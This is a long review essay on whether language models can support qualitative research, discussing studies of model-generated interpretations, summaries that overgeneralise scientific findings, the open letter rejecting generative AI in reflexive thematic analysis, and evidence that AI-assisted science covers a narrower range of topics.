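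A smaller study, *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), came closer to testing interpretation. It gave five models transcripts of interviews with eight mathematics teachers and asked them to write one sentence for each excerpt conveying what the speaker was trying to express. People then rated 60 of these sentences from 1 to 5. All five models had lower average scores for preserving nuance (3.0 to 3.5) than for coherence (4.1 to 4.9). GPT-5.1 scored highest on nuance, but 12 sentences per model are too few to rank the models with confidence.

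Han and colleagues also had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, grade the sentences. A model interpreted the excerpt "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" as astonishment. The human raters gave this interpretation 4.9, but the AI judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the excerpt did not mention astonishment. A model took another excerpt, "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", as a description of long experience in education, and the AI judge gave this full marks while the human raters gave it 2.2. A research team that relied on this judge to check its analysis would have rewarded literal paraphrase and marked down some of the best uses of context.

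### 167 interviews about diabetes care

These tests compare models with people who had time to read everything, which large projects often lack. Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis*, describe a study of diabetes care at 12 community health centres in the United States. The team had nine months to use 167 interviews, about 1.3 million words in total, to improve a programme for other centres. Extrapolating from a small sample, they estimated that coding everything by hand would take one person nearly two years of full-time work.

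The researchers used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. For the first task, the models grouped the researchers' summaries of each centre and drafted comparisons between centres. With this help, one researcher finished a comparison 30 per cent faster and another 55 per cent faster. The researchers kept most of the groupings but wrote the final comparisons themselves, because the models' drafts lacked detail that the centres could use. For example, the draft on remote appointments included the point that patients with diabetes often need tests in person. The researcher added that one centre had set up a clinic run by medical assistants to do those tests.

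The second task was to find evidence about 19 topics in the interviews themselves. The transcripts from half the centres were too long for GPT-4o to process at once, so the team had a program convert excerpts and questions into vectors and give GPT-4o the excerpts whose vectors were closest to each question. This method finds similar wording and subjects but can miss connections that depend on experience. One researcher had filed remarks about staff working together to teach patients under "team-based care", although the definition did not mention teaching.

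The researchers dealt with this by writing out their expectations as 177 narrower questions. They noticed that the model stuck too closely to any examples in a question and favoured success stories over problems, so they also asked each question without the examples and added another question about obstacles. The model had to support each point with a quotation, and a program checked that the quotation appeared in the transcript.

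Some losses remained. The model often treated one person's remark as true of a whole centre. When a topic did not apply to a centre, the search still returned loosely related passages, and the model summarised them as if they were relevant. On relations between patients and staff, a human coder focused more on how people treated one another than the model did, while the model focused more on structures and procedures.

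Many later models can process all of a centre's transcripts at once, so the transcripts no longer need to be cut into excerpts. These models may still generalise from one remark, since the earlier model did so even when the quotation it was summarising came from a single interview. The team assessed its own method on six interviews and four topics, and judged that the results differed about as much as those of two human researchers would.

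The study is nevertheless good evidence against the fourth premise in its general form. The team reports that it could not have used all the interviews by the deadline without the models. The interviews confirmed that the centres were struggling to keep staff, so the researchers added measures for staff wellbeing to the programme. In this case, language models gave qualitative knowledge more influence than it would otherwise have had, but this depended on researchers who already knew the material, went back to the transcripts and did not rely much on the models' summaries.

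### What people have built so far

Most AI systems for qualitative analysis attempt less than qualitative researchers do. In *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation*, Pi, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of analysis: restating what people said, sorting it into themes, inferring what they left unstated, and reinterpreting it through an outside theory. They classified 231 studies by human researchers and 69 papers that proposed ways to automate such work. The human studies mostly inferred unstated meaning or applied a theory, while the automated systems mostly restated or sorted. The automated systems usually produced a static map of themes and rarely explained how one thing led to another.

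Pi and colleagues found the human studies by keyword and drew a random sample, but collected the automated ones by following citations, so the proportions may not hold for either field as a whole. The finding also concerns what developers chose to build, which may be less than the models can do. That fits the moderate version of the critics' claim, in which choices about tools cause the loss. Pi and colleagues suspect a deeper limit at the higher levels, because a model has no access to the setting in which participants spoke and no experience of its own. They advise against replacing the analyst with a model in reflexive research, which an open letter by qualitative researchers also opposes.

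### Summaries that drop the limits of a study

Scientific findings have a context too, because they come from particular people, doses and periods. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original abstracts and articles to see whether the summaries kept this context. They counted a conclusion as broader than the original if the summary dropped a quantity or a reference to the participants, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into advice.

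One abstract reported that two specified doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The model's input included all these details of the trial, so missing information cannot explain the overgeneralisation.

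LLaMA 3.3 70B, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek broadened conclusions in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. The newer models in the study generally did worse than the older ones, and telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse for most of them. Three of the models also summarised 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for NEJM Journal Watch. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

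The test is strict enough to count a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as an overgeneralisation, though many readers would not mind that change. Even by this standard, summaries by three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the originals, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet still broadened 22 of 100 abstracts and narrowly missed the threshold for a significant difference. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), found that models rated sweeping, unquantified claims more highly than either scientists or laypeople did, which may explain why models overgeneralise.

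Nobody appears to have repeated the summary test on current models, but a related experiment suggests that greater ability alone won't fix the problem. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and asked models whether earlier work had already answered them. When asked to judge this directly, GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98 per cent of the questions as unstudied. It said plainly that a question was unstudied in only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers, and it tended to overstate what related papers had established. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged better but showed a larger gap between their direct judgements and their ordinary answers.

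Zyskind then built each answer from the model's own judgement and a separate check of every paper it cited, which raised the share of plain statements from 8 to 95 per cent. The model could identify the limits of the evidence here, but people who asked in the ordinary way rarely learned about them. Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that AI literature tools should report how much information they have removed and whether a reader can recover it. The quotations in the diabetes study let researchers return to the transcripts, but someone who reads only an ordinary answer from GPT-6 Astra would have to suspect that something was missing and then read the papers.

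## Whether interpretation needs a human interpreter

Most of the tests so far scored a model against answers that people had given. Some qualitative researchers do work that has no such answers, and many of them think a language model has no place in it, however good the model becomes. If they are right, the critics' fourth premise is true in principle of their kind of knowledge, and no test score can refute it.

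### Content analysis and reflexive thematic analysis

In content analysis, researchers fix a list of categories, write rules for applying them, and sort or count passages of text. If two coders put the same passage in different categories, one of them has made a mistake or the rules are unclear, so the team reports how often its coders agree.

The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed reflexive thematic analysis for a different purpose. The researcher reads the transcripts repeatedly, labels passages and builds themes from the labels, returning to earlier steps when later ones change their understanding. A theme has to make a point. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)*, quotes Braun and Clarke's example, in which "good experiences in healthcare" is only a topic, whereas "validation of my personhood" is an idea about what made the experiences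 good. *Exploring Participants' Experiences of Digital Health Interventions With Qualitative Methods* repeats their test that anything a researcher could have written before the analysis is a topic summary.

Suppose a patient mentions that the receptionist remembered her daughter's name. A coder with a fixed list files this under "staff, positive". A reflexive analyst might connect it with another patient's anger at a nurse who used his bed number, and build a theme about being treated as a person in hospital. Another reflexive analyst, who once worked as a receptionist, might see the unpaid effort of remembering names. Braun and Clarke hold that meaning is not fixed in the data, so coding can't be accurate or inaccurate. They say researchers should use their own background in the analysis and tell readers about it.

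| | Content analysis with fixed codes | Reflexive thematic analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | The team sets them before coding | The researcher builds themes along the way |
| How often something appears | Often the main result | No guide to its importance |
| Two analysts disagree | A problem to measure and reduce | Normal |
| The researcher's background | A source of bias | A resource, which the researcher describes |

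In *Sheep fatigue during transport*, researchers using the reflexive method deliberately gave no figures for how common each theme was, because a theme drawn from a few participants can matter more than a widespread one.

Louise Kidder and Michelle Fine called qualitative work that aims at consensus and general findings "small-q", and work that treats the researcher's subjectivity as a resource "Big-Q". Karhu, Smolander and Kasurinen (2026), in *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?*, explain the distinction to software engineers, who they say tend to see all qualitative research as small-q. One result is that developers try to prove that a model can do reflexive analysis by measuring its agreement with a human coder, a standard the method rejects. Susanne Friese makes the same complaint, although she is a leading advocate of using AI in qualitative research.

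### What the 419 researchers reject

In December 2025, *Qualitative Inquiry* published *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), an open letter by five scholars, including Braun, Clarke and Fine, backed by 419 researchers from 32 countries. The five scholars argue that only humans can do reflexive analysis, so generative AI should not be used in any phase of it, including initial coding. They give three reasons: the technology cannot make meaning, this kind of research is a human practice, and the technology harms workers and the environment.

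The ban covers Big-Q approaches, such as reflexive thematic analysis and phenomenology, the study of lived experience. Jowsey and colleagues contrast these with word-counting techniques such as content analysis, which they accept a computer can do. Their methodological objection therefore doesn't apply to a program that counts words in ethnographies. The ban also seems not to cover the diabetes care study, because its team chose the topics before searching the interviews.

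Critics often read the letter more widely. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, warns that it will leave the experiences of patients, workers and migrants unexamined, because few teams have the resources to analyse large collections by hand. Goh, who runs a company that sells an AI platform for qualitative research, cites a study of 371 transcripts of children's classroom discussions, in which AI matched expert analysts 96 per cent of the time, and a review of 298 reports for United Nations agencies. Goh presents both as reflexive research, but their main results are rates of agreement with experts, which suggests that they are small-q work and outside the letter's scope.

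The signatories are partly responsible for this confusion, because they also wrote that qualitative research should remain distinctly human, without specifying which kind. Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025) do intend the broader claim, arguing that generative AI is not a valid method in any kind of qualitative inquiry.

### Whether a model can make meaning

Jowsey and colleagues' first reason is that a language model predicts text statistically without understanding the world or the words, so its output may look like an interpretation even though nobody has interpreted anything.

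In 1950, Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether people could tell a machine's answers from a person's. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (De Paoli, 2025) takes a similar approach and proposes asking whether a researcher working with a model can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. Researchers cannot look inside a colleague's mind either, so they judge one another's understanding by the work.

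De Paoli also repeated an experiment led by Jowsey, whose team had asked Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to carry out an entire thematic analysis in one go on each of five datasets. One dataset consisted of interviews and focus groups with 12 parents and 21 practitioners about parenting with traits of borderline personality disorder. Copilot found no themes for the practitioners, and it invented seven of the eight quotations it supplied and altered the other. De Paoli gave the same material to GPT-4o one interview at a time, with separate steps for coding and for grouping the codes. This produced themes for both groups, and De Paoli traced all 21 quotations in a sample back to the transcripts, though the model had shortened four of them. Both the software and the procedure had changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but it does show that using a language model doesn't inevitably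 lead to invented quotations.

The rerun is much weaker evidence about reflexive analysis. GPT-4o's themes included "Support Systems and Community" and "Emotional Challenges in Parenting", which anyone could have written before reading the transcripts. By Braun and Clarke's test, they are topic summaries. Some of the themes in the human study that De Paoli used for comparison, such as "Support for children", are topic summaries too. That study's team had used two coders and a shared framework. De Paoli showed that a model could do roughly what this team had done, which was not reflexive thematic analysis.

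A stronger model might well produce a phrase like "validation of my personhood", but the signatories would reply that it didn't come from anyone's understanding. A reader of Goh's article similarly commented that the argument is conceptual, not empirical. De Paoli considers this a weakness, since no evidence could count against such a position. But people are entitled to define a method by how they carry it out as well as by its results, though that definition doesn't establish whether the output is worth reading.

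Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer (2026), in *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?*, think the question of whether AI understands text can be left open. They point out that generative AI is a varied set of models rather than one method, and that researchers can run and configure many of them on their own computers. A model that responds to how people use words in context can suggest a rival reading of a passage or look for cases that contradict a theme, whether or not it understands the text. The researcher keeps control of the interpretation, records the instructions they give the model, and analyses part of the material independently for comparison.

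This reply shows a gap in the argument. If a model can't make meaning, it can't be the interpreter. But a search engine can't make meaning either, and few people would ban one from a reflexive project. To justify excluding AI from every phase, the signatories also have to show that its help makes the human's interpretation worse.

### Whether help spoils the work

Their second reason might fill the gap. In Karhu and colleagues' summary, humans do qualitative research with or about other humans to understand people and social processes. But using tools doesn't make an activity less human. In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) compare language models to the software that qualitative researchers already use to support their analysis, and think AI can be legitimate when the researcher stays firmly in charge. *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative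 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also opposes a categorical ban.

The medical researcher Trisha Greenhalgh shares the signatories' worries about meaning, bias and the environment but not their conclusion. In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, Greenhalgh argues that the debate should be about epistemic authority, meaning who decides what the analysis concludes, and separates AI-led analysis from human-led practice. This is a better dividing line than whether a researcher used a chatbot at all, but it may be hard to apply. Suppose a model proposes 20 themes and the researcher keeps 18. She decided whether to keep each theme, but if she read only the passages the model had picked out, it is doubtful that she led the analysis.

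Karhu and colleagues distinguish between a model that works beside the researcher as a second analyst and one that acts as an intermediary between the researcher and the people under study, for instance by conducting the interviews or answering questions about the transcripts. *Engaged and Responsible Scholarship* (2025) objects to the intermediary role, arguing that it distorts the conditions under which sound knowledge can emerge. Karhu and colleagues doubt that either role suits Big-Q work. They note that a human second analyst can explain her background, whereas nobody can say much about how a model's training data shaped its reading. They see no such obstacle for small-q work, though they expect the speed of AI to tempt researchers into doing more of it.

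Nguyen-Trung and Friese take almost the opposite view in the paper that Glessmer discusses. They regard coding as a workaround for human memory, which can't hold a whole set of interviews at once. They see no point in making a model imitate human coding, because it doesn't have that problem. They recommend that researchers use the model to question the transcripts and get summaries, quotations and contrasting views, then work out for themselves how and why these matter. They say that researchers already think with books, diagrams and colleagues, and that a model is one more partner.

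That refutes the idea that reflexive researchers must think alone. It is less convincing about coding, because coding also makes people read every line. Karhu and colleagues think it very likely that researchers learn less from reading AI output than from dealing directly with participants and data. Glessmer likes the idea of using a model to find half-remembered quotations, but fears that people under time pressure will stop questioning fluent summaries. These expectations are reasonable, but neither Glessmer nor Karhu and colleagues tested them.

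The best example of AI helping reflection comes from the classroom study in Goh. The model counted a pupil's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument, although the human analysts had dismissed it, and the disagreement made them reconsider what they meant by reasoning. Goh concludes that AI can prompt reflexivity in people without being reflexive itself. The example depends on people having formed their own view first, so it supports using AI as a second analyst much more than as a go-between.

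### Harm to workers and the environment

The signatories' third reason is environmental damage and the exploitation of workers in the Global South, including people who filter toxic material out of AI systems. They describe this as more an ethical objection than a methodological one. Glessmer (2026) singles out the passage for praise in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*.

If these harms were enough by themselves to rule out AI, they would also rule it out for content analysis and for writing emails, so they can't explain why the ban covers only reflexive research. The signatories connect the harms to their other reasons, which makes sense because harm is harder to excuse when the tool can't do the job. But then this third reason adds weight only if the first two have already shown that AI is of little use for reflexive research.

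Greenhalgh wants rules and oversight to deal with the harms. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest smaller models and community projects that ask permission for the text they use, which may make future work less harmful but doesn't undo the harm in existing systems. Karhu and colleagues cite the sociologist Kathryn Wheeler's argument that individual researchers can't bear the whole responsibility while a few companies control the technology. That is a good case for regulation, but it doesn't help a researcher with 30 transcripts decide how to analyse them now. Goh points out that without AI, some interviews will never be analysed because nobody will have the time.

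### Tools made for interpretation

Beltoft and Galke think qualitative researchers and computer scientists have both accepted the wrong tools. Qualitative researchers who make do with ChatGPT often apologise for it in their limitations sections. The reputation of qualitative reasoning as subjective and unscientific has put computer scientists off building anything better. Beltoft and Galke want systems that keep track of who is speaking, when and in what setting, preserve contradictions between accounts, show how each suggestion came about, and run on the researcher's own machines. They also suggest a tool that prompts researchers to spell out their own assumptions.

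They concede more to the signatories than their optimism suggests. They write that perspective is part of the method in reflexive work, and that a language model by design has no single point of view to describe. If so, better design can produce a better assistant but not an interpreter. They also want the same data and settings to give the same result every time. That is sensible for software, but reflexive researchers don't expect it of themselves, so a tool that did this would still leave the interpretation to be done.

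Jowsey and colleagues would presumably reject even this assistant if it suggested codes at the start. The two camps therefore disagree about how early help will affect the person who gets it.

### Two analyses with the same words

In a thought experiment, a researcher interviews 30 people who care for a parent with dementia and spends a year analysing the interviews. A language model then receives the transcripts and produces the same analysis, word for word. This is possible in principle, because a language model can output any string of words, however unlikely.

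Reflexive researchers usually tell readers who they are. If a human and an AI produced identical reports containing the sentence "I cared for my own mother", it could be true in the human's report but would be false in the AI's. Without such sentences, both reports consist of themes and evidence.

The themes are equally true in both copies, because whether hospital staff treat these carers as visitors does not depend on who wrote it down. Braun and Clarke might prefer to speak of insight instead of truth, but a reader will find the same insight in both.

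The two copies may not be equally justified, even though a reader can check the same quotations in both. The researcher was in the room and may have noticed a long pause or a locked bedroom door that isn't recorded in the transcript. If a theme rests partly on such things, she has grounds for it that the model lacks, and the model's agreement with her is partly luck. Her advantage comes from having been there, so a human who has only the transcripts lacks it too, and field notes or a video would give the model some of it. Readers would also want to know how often a model's analyses are sound. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a comparison from research on human-robot interaction, found systematic differences between model and human analyses, especially where lived experience mattered.

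The copies also differ in who answers for them. A carer who thinks the report misrepresents her can confront the researcher, who can explain her reasons, change her mind or apologise. Someone who publishes the model's copy can accept the blame, but can't explain the reasoning without going back to the transcripts and doing some of the analysis.

The last difference is that after a year the researcher can answer questions the report doesn't cover, such as how these families would react to a new rule on hospital visits. Someone who commissioned the model's copy knows only what is in the report. An official who has never met the carers and just reads the report learns the same from either copy.

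The signatories' position doesn't depend on a difference in truth. If they mean that a model's text can't express a good interpretation, the identical copies are evidence against them. If they mean that only a person can understand the interpretation, they may be right. In that case, the model has not done reflexive thematic analysis, however good its text is, because the method includes a researcher who reflects.

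Accountability and the researcher's own understanding make a much stronger case for a human interpreter. They matter when participants are owed an explanation, or when somebody will have to use the knowledge in situations that the report did not foresee. They also limit what a language model can do about the fourth premise. A model may preserve a good deal of context in its written analysis, but an institution that buys the analysis without employing anyone who has done the interpreting still lacks part of what a researcher would have brought.

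Neither reason supports a ban on AI in every phase. In a third version of the story, the researcher does the interviews herself, lets a model suggest the first codes, throws out many of them, rereads the transcripts and arrives at the same report. She was in the room and she can answer to the carers. Researchers could test whether she understands them as well as she would have without the model. They could randomly assign people to code their own interviews with or without a model, and question them a month later about what the interviewees said. The questions would need checkable answers, because Messeri and Crockett warn of illusions of understanding, in which people who use AI may think they know more than they do.

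## Whether AI narrows what science studies

Messeri and Crockett think whole fields of science, like individual researchers, could come to overestimate what they understand. They fear that scientists who adopt AI will study fewer kinds of questions in fewer ways without noticing. The critics' fifth premise is that people give less weight to contextual and qualitative knowledge as they adopt AI, and this is that premise applied to science.

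### Four roles and two monocultures

Messeri and Crockett, an anthropologist and a psychologist, read papers in which scientists described what AI could do for research, and sorted these uses into four roles. An Oracle would read a literature too large for any person and suggest hypotheses. A Surrogate would produce data that are hard to collect, for example by answering questionnaires in place of human participants. A Quant would analyse datasets too big or complex for people. An Arbiter would screen manuscripts and predict which findings other laboratories could replicate. The roles create work for one another, since Surrogates would produce datasets for Quants to analyse, and Oracles would summarise and Arbiters would judge the extra papers.

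Messeri and Crockett think AI is likely to produce a "monoculture of knowing", in which scientists favour the questions and methods that suit AI. They compare this to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to pests. Something similar happened when social scientists moved their studies online and came to use self-reports more than measures of behaviour, because questionnaires are easy to put on a website. Messeri and Crockett expect questions that require attention to subjectivity and nuance to lose out in the same way.

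In a "monoculture of knowers", a single standpoint replaces the varied standpoints of scientists. AI carries the outlook of its developers and training data, though it may seem neutral. Messeri and Crockett point out that when nearly all scientists came from similar backgrounds, they mistook their shared outlook for a neutral one. They also cite research showing that scientists' choice of topics correlates with their race and gender, which suggests that a more uniform group would leave some topics out.

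They predict three illusions that would hide the damage:

- Explanatory depth: a scientist whose program predicts something accurately believes she understands why it happens.
- Exploratory breadth: scientists take the hypotheses that AI can test for all the hypotheses anyone could test.
- Objectivity: scientists believe that AI has no standpoint, or that it can represent every standpoint.

Experiments provide evidence for the illusion of depth. People who looked up explanations on the internet overestimated what they knew themselves, and so did students who answered test questions with AI's help. Messeri and Crockett anticipate the other two illusions, but support them mostly with reasoning rather than experimental evidence.

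Messeri and Crockett's paper is an argument about where science could go. The papers they read were largely proposals, which show what some scientists hoped for but not how most of them work. Messeri and Crockett also accept that any new tool can create a monoculture when scientists rush to use it. They think AI is more dangerous because it has so many uses, and because scientists may trust it as a colleague with superhuman abilities. The part of their case that rests on AI turning language into numbers has weakened. In the diabetes care study, a language model let researchers use interviews they would otherwise have had no time to analyse.

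### A measurement across 41 million papers

If Messeri and Crockett are right, we should expect research that uses AI to cover a narrower range of topics than other research. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2026) looks for this pattern in 41.3 million English-language papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes the social sciences and humanities, as well as mathematics and computer science, where researchers develop AI itself.

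They trained a small language model to recognise papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. They first trained it on papers from eight AI journals and conferences, contrasted with a random sample of other papers. They then used the model to find more journals and conferences that published mainly AI work, and retrained it on those. Twelve experts labelled a sample of papers from every field, with three judging each paper. The experts almost always agreed, and the model's F1 score against their labels was 0.875. The model identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

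"AI" here includes a wide range of methods. Two of the most common were support vector machines, which sort cases into classes, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique more than a century old. Language models were also common, but most of the period predates them.

To measure how much ground a group of papers covers, Hao and colleagues used another language model to turn each title and abstract into a vector of 768 numbers. Papers on similar subjects get similar vectors. In each field they drew 1,000 AI papers at random, found the average c of their vectors, and measured the distance from c to the farthest paper. They called this the group's knowledge extent:

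KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the vector of paper i. They did the same with 1,000 papers that did not use AI, repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times, and compared the medians. The AI papers had a smaller extent in all six fields and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. Overall, their median extent was 4.63 per cent smaller.

Their other main measure, follow-on engagement, shows whether papers that cite the same work also cite one another. If n papers cite a work, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of them, and k is the number of pairs in which one paper cites the other:

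EG = 2k / (n(n − 1))

For example, five papers that cite the same work form ten pairs. If three of those pairs are linked by a citation, engagement is 30 per cent. Engagement was 22 per cent lower around AI papers than around other papers, so 30 per cent would fall to about 23 per cent.

| Measure | AI papers or their authors, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Knowledge extent of 1,000 papers | 4.63% smaller |
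| Follow-on engagement | 22% lower |
| Knowledge extent of one paper and those that cite it | 3.46% larger |
| Inequality of citations (0 = equal, 1 = one paper gets them all) | 0.754, against 0.690 |
| Papers per researcher per year | 3.02 times more |
| Citations per researcher per year | 4.84 times more |

Scientists who used AI also led their first research project 1.37 years earlier on average. Individual scientists therefore have an incentive to use AI, even though AI-assisted research as a whole covers a narrower range of topics.

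Hao and colleagues examined why scientists use AI more on some topics than others. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and priority for funders made almost no difference, but the amount of available data did. They conclude that AI draws scientists towards topics with plenty of data and away from questions such as the origins of natural phenomena, where data are necessarily scarce. A summary from the UChicago Data Science Institute, *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, calls for incentives for research in data-poor areas.

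If AI narrows what science studies, it would not be the first technology to do so. James Evans reported in 2008 that as journals went online, scientists cited fewer and more recent articles.

### What the comparison leaves open

The 4.63 per cent figure is a difference between two groups of papers, although the paper's abstract describes it as a shrinkage that AI adoption causes. If scientists wrote their AI papers in addition to everything they would have written anyway, science as a whole would cover at least as wide a range of topics as before. That range would shrink only if they dropped other topics to work with AI. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

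Papers that share a method will probably cover a narrower range than papers that don't. A thousand papers that all used electron microscopes would presumably have a smaller extent than a thousand that didn't, but that wouldn't show that the microscope had narrowed science. Comparing AI with other widely used methods would be a useful check. Shared vocabulary may add to the effect, because abstracts that mention neural networks resemble one another whatever their subject.

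Knowledge extent also depends on a single paper, the one farthest from the average. An invented example with papers placed along a line shows the problem:

| Positions of five papers | Average position | Extent | Average distance from the average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 4 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 0, 0, 4, 8, 8 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |

The papers in the first row have the larger extent, although most of them are closer together. Repeating the procedure 1,000 times makes the result more stable but doesn't change what it measures. Hao and colleagues also measured how evenly papers were spread across subjects and again found AI papers more concentrated, so the finding is probably not just an artefact of the formula.

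The engagement result also has a possible harmless explanation. A kidney specialist and a plant biologist who use the same program to count cells in images would both cite the paper that introduced it, but would have no reason to cite each other. This would fit the finding that papers citing an AI paper cover slightly more ground than those citing a non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues instead see a problem they call "lonely crowds", in which many scientists work on the same popular problem without building on one another's results.

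As evidence, they examined 590 million pairs of papers that cited the same work. Pairs in which neither paper cited the other were usually farther apart in subject than pairs in which one did, as one would expect of papers by a kidney specialist and a plant biologist. But the closest of these unconnected pairs were 76.5 per cent closer than the closest connected ones, which suggests that some scientists duplicated work they did not know about. Part of that gap may be chance, because there were about ten times as many unconnected pairs, and the closest pairs in a larger set tend to be closer.

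None of this measures qualitative knowledge. The 24.3 million medical papers presumably include many interview studies, but Hao and colleagues did not separate them out, and the study does not cover the fields that rely most on interviews and observation. It supports the claim that AI research clusters where data are plentiful, but it doesn't show that qualitative researchers have lost grants or jobs. Testing this would require tracking the funding, jobs and journal space that qualitative research receives in fields that adopted AI early, and comparing them with what it receives in similar fields that adopted AI later.

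Qualitative work could lose ground indirectly, even if nobody decided against it. If papers that use AI are cited more, and reflexive researchers refuse to use it, committees that count citations will favour other researchers. Hao and colleagues' figures make this plausible, though they come from the natural sciences, where citation habits are different.

### Whether better AI reverses the effect

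The economist Joshua Gans thinks the effect of AI depends on how capable it is. In *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (2025), he models AI as a tool for interpolation, or filling gaps between things scientists already know. In his model, scientists ignore a weak tool and limit their ambition to match what a moderately capable one can do. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on how AI affects research and development, scientists in Gans's models turn to more novel research only once AI becomes capable enough.

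A simplified version shows why. Suppose a scientist working alone would choose a question three steps away from existing knowledge. A tool that can fill gaps of half a step does not change her choice. If the tool can fill gaps of two steps, she does better to choose a question two steps away, because the tool can then fill in everything in between. If it can fill gaps of five steps, she has a reason to choose a question more than three steps away.

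If Gans is right, Hao and colleagues may have measured the middle stage. Most of the AI in their data was made for narrow tasks, and their results for language models, which they call preliminary, run only to early 2025. Gans's model cannot show when the turning point comes, or whether it has already passed. Gans also assumes that new findings lie between old ones or just beyond them, which leaves out research that changes the question. *Bridging Distant Ideas* notes that in some research settings AI has drawn attention to less-explored areas.

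Language models may also change what scientists read. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, published in *Science*, Kusumegi and colleagues studied papers from three large preprint archives and found that scientists who used language models produced more papers and drew on more varied earlier work. This is evidence against a simple narrowing of science, although scientists who read more widely do not necessarily study a wider range of questions. Requarth, in *AI won’t fix a broken system*, writes that funders treat AI as an accelerator without asking what slows science down. On that view, more papers would be a poor sign of progress, even if their references were more varied.

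### Research that is convenient

Counting papers can't show how a convenient method displaces another. In *Convenience AI* (2025), the philosophers Sabina Leonelli and Alexander Mussgnug describe how this might happen. They discuss cases in which researchers use AI mainly to save time on tasks they regard as routine. They build on the philosopher Ulrich Krohs, who described biologists running experiments largely because standard equipment made them cheap and easy. In one metabolism research programme, the equipment recorded only whether each component of a cell was present or absent. Krohs argued that these data were too coarse to test the programme's main hypothesis about how cells regulate themselves.

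Leonelli and Mussgnug's most relevant case is the measurement of poverty. Household surveys are expensive and censuses are often out of date, so researchers have trained programs to estimate poverty from satellite images and mobile phone records. The programs can produce frequent estimates for individual villages, and during the Covid-19 pandemic they did so without exposing interviewers to infection.

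The programs can underestimate extreme poverty, which aid agencies most need to find. A program that estimates wealth partly from the presence of roads can't show whether a new road has made a village richer. Programs also predict what a household owns much better than its income or consumption, and most estimate an index of assets. Each measure reflects a view of what poverty is. Economists have revised these views through theoretical argument and qualitative research, but a program trained on one index will keep reproducing the view behind it.

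Leonelli and Mussgnug point out that a survey is often the only time anyone from a research project meets the people it concerns. Interviewers, who usually live much closer to those people than the economists do, also notice things that can improve the next survey. Satellite images can replace the survey answers, but not this contact or what the interviewers notice.

Leonelli and Mussgnug also describe how a task can lose value. Researchers who find interviewing dull are happy to automate it. Once a machine does it, the task seems even less worthy of a scientist's time, so fewer people examine what the machine leaves out. People who chose the tool to save effort also have little reason to check it.

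Leonelli and Mussgnug fairly acknowledge that time saved on surveys could go into longer conversations with poor communities, which might be more useful than questionnaires. The old surveys also used standard forms that left out context, so a program trained on them lacks it too. Leonelli and Mussgnug write that cheap predictions "might threaten investment" in qualitative studies of poverty, but they give no figures showing whether that investment has fallen. The case is good evidence that AI can fix a particular definition in place, but it only suggests that AI could reduce investment in qualitative research.

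### Environmental intelligence

In *Environmental Intelligence*, Leonelli (2025) argues that people have long understood AI as an attempt to mechanise human ingenuity and overcome the limits of nature. She proposes instead that the aim should be to develop digital technology and data-intensive systems that sustain and enhance life on Earth. The Harvard Data Science Review published the article with 13 commentaries (Anand, 2025), including Williamson's *Context and Rhetoric* (2025).

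*A Systematic Analysis of AI Trends in Environmental Research* examined 106 articles on AI and the environment published in Nature and Science between 2014 and 2024. Of the studies in these articles, 72.1 per cent made forecasts, 21.2 per cent assessed impacts and 6.7 per cent dealt with mitigation. Showing that AI caused this imbalance would require the same breakdown for environmental research without AI, which may also favour forecasts.

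A different aim would change which projects researchers begin, but they would still need a way to use knowledge that no dataset contains. For that, Leonelli relies on working with communities. In a 2026 talk, *Environmental Intelligence: Rebuilding the Foundations of AI*, she gave the example of Pianeta Lab, in which an Italian non-governmental organisation and a public science laboratory in Munich support people working on social and environmental problems. Such projects could broaden research locally. It is less clear whether they can influence the large AI developers, since Leonelli and Mussgnug themselves describe an AI research agenda that increasingly follows commercial priorities.

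The preference for forecasts suggests another reason why AI research clusters in certain areas. A forecast is easy to score because it can be compared with what happened on the predicted day. It takes longer to judge whether a plan to protect a river worked, because the river might have recovered anyway. Scientists may therefore use AI where answers are easy to check, and those areas may also have plenty of data.

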